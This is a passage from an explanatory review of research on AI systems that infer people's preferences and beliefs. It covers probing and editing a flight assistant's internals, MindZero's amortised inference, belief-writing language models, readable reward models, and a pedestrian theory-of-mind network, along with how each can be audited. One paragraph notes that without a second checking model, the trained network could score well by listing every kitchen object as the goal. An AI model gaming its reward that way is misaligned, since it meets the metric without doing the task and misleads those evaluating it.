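A network can encode a belief without using it, so the researchers overwrote part of the internal activity with the pattern typical of, say, a traveller who wants low prices. They then checked whether the recommendation responded as the exact assistant's would. It did so 77 percent of the time in the version trained on the assistant and 52 percent of the time, close to chance, in the version trained on right answers. Both figures give equal weight to cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it should stay the same. The successful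 edits covered eight layers and more than thirty tokens, and editing a single layer and token had no effect. In the upper layers, the probes could still find the belief, but changing it there did not affect the recommendation.

Finally, Tsvilodub and colleagues applied the exact assistant's formula to the beliefs that the probes recovered and computed new recommendations. Agreement rose from 84 to 86 percent for the version trained on the assistant, and from 69 to 78 percent for the other. The first version's original recommendations therefore make nearly full use of its beliefs, and most of its remaining errors come from the beliefs themselves. The second version encodes information about the traveller that its recommendations don't fully use.

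This is encouraging for anyone who wants to audit a network, but the method requires an existing explicit model. The researchers trained the probes on the exact assistant's beliefs, and the web shop has no exact assistant, so an auditor there would have nothing to train them on.

### Training a network to do the inference

Both training methods in the flight study required a simulated traveller whose tastes the researchers knew. *MindZero* avoids this by using the explicit model as a judge instead of a teacher. The network watches someone act, lists several hypotheses about their goal, and gives each a probability q. It then receives a training reward:

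reward = Σ q × [ln P(actions | hypothesis) + ln P(hypothesis)] − Σ q × ln q

The first sum is higher when the network gives more probability to hypotheses that are plausible and explain the actions. The second, the entropy term, is higher when the network spreads its probability more evenly. Their combined reward is highest when the network outputs the exact posterior over the listed hypotheses. For the single walk to the café, with the original even prior, the posterior of 0.94 and 0.06 gives a reward of −0.94. Complete certainty that the walker prefers the café gives −1.01, and an even split gives −1.68. Without the entropy term, that certainty would give the highest reward.

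After training, the network produces its hypotheses and probabilities directly, with no planner. This is called *amortised inference* because the developer does the costly computation once, during training, instead of repeating it for each new person. The table compares MindZero with AutoToM, which uses a language model to build and evaluate a new explicit model for every question. Computation is in trillions of arithmetic operations per question. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 percent.

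| Method | Grid world, correct | Computation | Household, correct | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 38% | 3.6 | 35% | 4.0 |
| AutoToM, same small model | 49% | 344 | 51% | 23 |
| MindZero, same small model | 95% | 3.6 | 78% | 4.4 |
| AutoToM, Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | not public | 80% | not public |

With the same small model, MindZero was far more accurate than AutoToM and used between 5 and 96 times less computation. But MindZero had trained on thousands of questions of the same kind, while AutoToM had no training in either world. The computation figures also leave out MindZero's training, which took four high-end graphics processors, plus four more for the household world to run a much larger language model as the judge. AutoToM with a strong language model was still slightly ahead of MindZero in the household world.

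MindZero also guided a simulated helper that fetched things for someone doing chores. The helper sped up the chores by 19.1 percent, compared with 2.3 percent for the same small model without this training and 17.7 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. The gain fell to 10.3 percent when the network could give only one hypothesis, and to 5.2 percent without the entropy term. A second language model checked whether each goal made sense. Without this check, the network could do well by including every kitchen object in the goal, since anything the person picked up would then fit.

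Twelve students also did four of the chores with help. MindZero sped them up by 19.7 percent and Gemini 3 Flash by 23.4 percent, a difference that could easily be chance with so few people. These tests provide little evidence about transfer, because the researchers had also used one of the two test apartments for training, and the chores were of the same kinds as in training.

Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, taught a network to choose questions as well as interpret the answers. In one task, a simulated user has hidden weights for eight attributes of films. The assistant may ask ten questions of the form "do you prefer this film to that one?" and must then recommend one of 40 other films. The teacher is a small Bayesian program that interprets the answers with the Bradley-Terry formula and asks the question with the highest *expected information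 gain*. If yes-or-no answers are reliable, this is the question whose answer is hardest to predict. A question then yields 0.47 bits of information on average if the program gives one answer a 90 percent probability, and 1 bit if it gives both answers equal probability.

The other two tasks are decoding hidden circuits by testing them and guessing a secret word. For each task, Li and colleagues trained two versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on records of the teacher performing the task. One version learned only the teacher's questions and decisions. The other also learned to write down the teacher's belief before each move, such as its estimate of the user's eight weights.

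| Task | No extra training | Actions only | Actions and written beliefs | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the user's best film | 3% | 9% | 35% | 41% |
| Decoded every circuit | 0% | 92% | 93% | 100% |
| Guesses needed to find the word | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Writing the beliefs down made little difference for circuits, where the answers to the questions are most of the solution, but it mattered a lot for films. There, the version trained only on actions asked useful questions but couldn't turn the answers into a good recommendation. Applying the correct calculation to that version's questions and answers recovered much of the teacher's success.

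A model trained on any two of the tasks was no better than an untrained one on the third, and in one case it was worse. Training did transfer in the flight study, but the tasks there were much more alike. Choosing a hotel and choosing a flight both mean working out what someone likes from their past choices, while guessing a word has little in common with testing a circuit. Together, the studies suggest that networks learn a procedure that carries over to similar problems, not Bayesian inference in general.

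Replacing the teacher's approximate inference with exact inference made the circuit student worse, even though both teachers solved every circuit. Li and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. It is also unclear whether this kind of training saves any computation on such small tasks, where the teacher already needs little computation and is more accurate than its student. Training would be worthwhile when the explicit method is slow, or when the network can be used where the program can't.

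### Making learned preferences readable

The simplest way to make a reward model more readable is to give it named inputs. Oprea and Bâra added four to the text: the answer's length, whether it refuses the request, its toxicity and how closely it matches the question. They tested ten language models on a public set of human comparisons. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no model scored above 0.74 from the text alone, and the best scored 0.84 with the extra inputs.

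A developer can see from the weight on length whether the reward model directly favours long answers. Even if that weight is zero, the network could still favour them, because it also takes the text as input and can infer length from it. The formula also has terms that combine the named inputs with the text, and Oprea and Bâra found that such combinations affected the scores even where each input alone had little effect. Checking for a length bias therefore means testing the whole reward model on short and long versions of the same answer.

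Wojtowicz and colleagues go further and express the whole preference model in words. A language model reads pairs of options, writes reasons why someone might choose each, and condenses the reasons into ten or fifteen named dimensions. For films, these include emotional depth, action and humour. A neural network represents each film internally as 4,096 numbers, and the method finds a direction in that space for each dimension. The fitted model of a person has one weight per dimension, and a Bradley-Terry model uses these weights to predict the person's choices.

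Users can read these weights and correct them. Suppose someone picks a film that beats the alternative by 2 on emotional depth and by 2 on historical accuracy. The choice can't separate the two, so the model might give each a weight of 0.5. It would then predict a 62 percent chance that this person prefers a film that is 2 higher on history and 1 lower on emotion. If the person replies that they don't care about history, and the weights move to 0.1 for history and 0.9 for emotion, the prediction falls to 33 percent. (These numbers are illustrative.)

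Two experiments tested this, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 people choosing films. After 20 choices per person, using the named dimensions improved predictions by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with using the same number of random directions. For dilemmas, letting people accept or remove the model's inferences added another 4.5 points, and letting them pick a level, from "prefer to skip" to "love", added 2.3. For films, picking a level added 2.6 points, but accepting or removing inferences did not improve predictions.

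People clearly preferred the film profiles they had corrected by accepting or removing inferences, even though those profiles predicted their choices no better. A user's approval is therefore not enough to validate a profile.

The named dimensions also leave a lot out, capturing about 15 percent of the variation between options for dilemmas and films, and 6 percent for answers from language models. Much of the variation may have nothing to do with anyone's preferences, and the named dimensions predicted choices at least as well as the ten directions that capture the most variation, so the omission is less serious than it sounds. But the experiments with people didn't cover answers from language models, which matter most to reward models. A reader can check what the model infers about humour, but has nothing to correct if they care about something that isn't on the list.

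Qiu and colleagues tried an even more direct method. After five rounds, the simulated traveller asked the network questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" Ordinary code then worked out a recommendation from the answers. This generally produced better recommendations than asking the network for a flight. It also guarantees that the stated preferences are the ones behind the recommendation, since the code uses nothing else. In Li and colleagues' film task, the student also wrote down its beliefs and nearly always recommended the film with the highest score on its own list, but nothing forced it to.

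Written beliefs can also go wrong without warning. In about 2 percent of the word games, the student dropped the secret word from its list of remaining candidates, then repeated a wrong guess until the game ended. Its notes contained no measure of confidence that could have helped detect the mistake. However, a person can easily find the error by checking the list against the clues.

### Networks with separate beliefs and desires

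Neural networks can also predict behaviour from a record of past actions. ToMnet, which Rabinowitz and colleagues presented in 2018, learned to do this for many simulated agents. It summarises each agent as a list of numbers, none of which stands for a particular belief or desire.

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) built a network with separate outputs for preferences and beliefs. Its input includes the path of a simulated pedestrian walking to one of 24 places, some of which the pedestrian wrongly believes are closed. One output estimates how much the pedestrian likes each place, and the other estimates whether the pedestrian believes it is open. The last part of the network predicts the destination from only these two outputs and the path so far. An inspector can therefore change a belief and see what happens to the prediction,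 as in a probabilistic program.

The researchers compared this network with an explicit inverse planner that had the map and the way the pedestrians walk built in. Halfway along the path, the network identified the right destination 36 percent of the time and the planner 35 percent. For pedestrians new to both, the planner was right 40 percent of the time and the network 36 percent. With the whole path visible, the planner was right 93 percent of the time and the network 56 percent.

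Editing desires worked well, but editing beliefs had little effect. When the researchers replaced a pedestrian's estimated tastes with a wish for one kind of place, such as somewhere to eat, the predicted probability of going to such a place rose by 34 percentage points on average. Editing the beliefs to mark the true destination as closed should have reduced its probability to zero, because simulated pedestrians never head for a place they believe is closed. Instead, the probability fell by 1.5 percentage points, or by 2.4 for new pedestrians. Removing the belief output changed the network's accuracy by less than one point.

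The network has an output labelled "belief", but its predictions hardly depend on it. This isn't apparent from the diagram of the network's parts, and only the edits revealed it. The output matters so little partly because false beliefs were rare in the training data, where a pedestrian thought at most five of the 24 places were closed. An explicit planner doesn't need examples to learn that people avoid places they think are closed, because a programmer can write that in.

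The network also needs a label for every belief and desire during training. A simulator can supply these labels, but no large dataset of real people's movements records what each person believed. Doering and colleagues suggest using indirect evidence of beliefs, such as whether people change their route only after a rail operator announces a disruption. Until someone tries this, an inspector can check the network's belief output only for simulated pedestrians.

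### How the approaches compare

| | Explicit program | Reward model | Network trained with an explicit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | A few actions per person, and an expert to write the model | A large set of human comparisons | Many example interactions, and an explicit teacher or judge |
| Coverage | Only what the model lists | Any text | Tasks similar to the training |
| Speed | Milliseconds to minutes per step | One run of the network | One run of the network |
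| Calibration | Good if the model fits the person | No direct test against a program | More decisive than its teacher in the flight task |
| What a person can check | Assumptions, posterior and effect of edits | Scores for chosen examples | Stated beliefs, and some internal ones through probes |

No published study seems to have fitted both an inverse-planning program and a reward model to the same people's choices, so the second column is based on what each method is designed to do. The closest comparisons are the flight task, where the network learned from the program, and the pedestrian example, where it learned from a simulator.

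The exact flight assistant needed no training examples and reached 81 percent accuracy after seeing five of a user's choices. The networks needed 6,240 training conversations to come close, and the most effective ones came from the exact assistant. Programs and networks therefore compete less than they appear to in the table, since someone had to write the program before it could produce those conversations. A reward model doesn't need such a program, but it usually learns what people in general prefer, whereas the other methods here infer what one person wants.

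The strongest argument for neural networks is coverage. A reward model can score a poem or an apology, for which nobody has written a list of possible goals, although the results below 0.74 show that its scores can be poor. An explicit program can't be used until someone has described the choice in the program's terms.

How much faster a trained network is depends heavily on the explicit method it is compared with. MindZero is much faster than AutoToM, which spends its time calling a language model. Sequential Inverse Plan Search is fast in a gem maze, and nobody seems to have timed it against a trained network on the same problem. In a small world with known rules, the network may have no speed advantage.

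Calibration is harder to compare. The exact flight assistant should be well calibrated for the simulated travellers, because they match its assumptions, but not for real ones. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the trained networks put more probability on their top-ranked flight than the assistant did, and that an α of 4 described them better than an α of 1. If two flights' expected utilities differ by 0.5, the better one then gets a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.62. An assistant that asks for confirmation only when its confidence is low would ask less often with such a network, even if its recommendations were the same. The MindZero results cover accuracy and speed but not calibration.

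**Auditability** is, in principle, an advantage of explicit programs. Of the five steps of an audit, a reward model allows tests on known cases and on new behaviour, but it has no list of hypotheses to read and no discount parameter to set to zero. Networks with readable parts are easier to audit, but the pedestrian study shows why an auditor should test those parts before trusting that they do what their names suggest. The closest thing to a test of whether readability helps is the study in which nearly 600 people corrected inferences about themselves, but they were not looking for faults in a system. A direct test could plant the same fault, such as an undue preference for long answers, in a program and a reward model, and count how many auditors find it in each.
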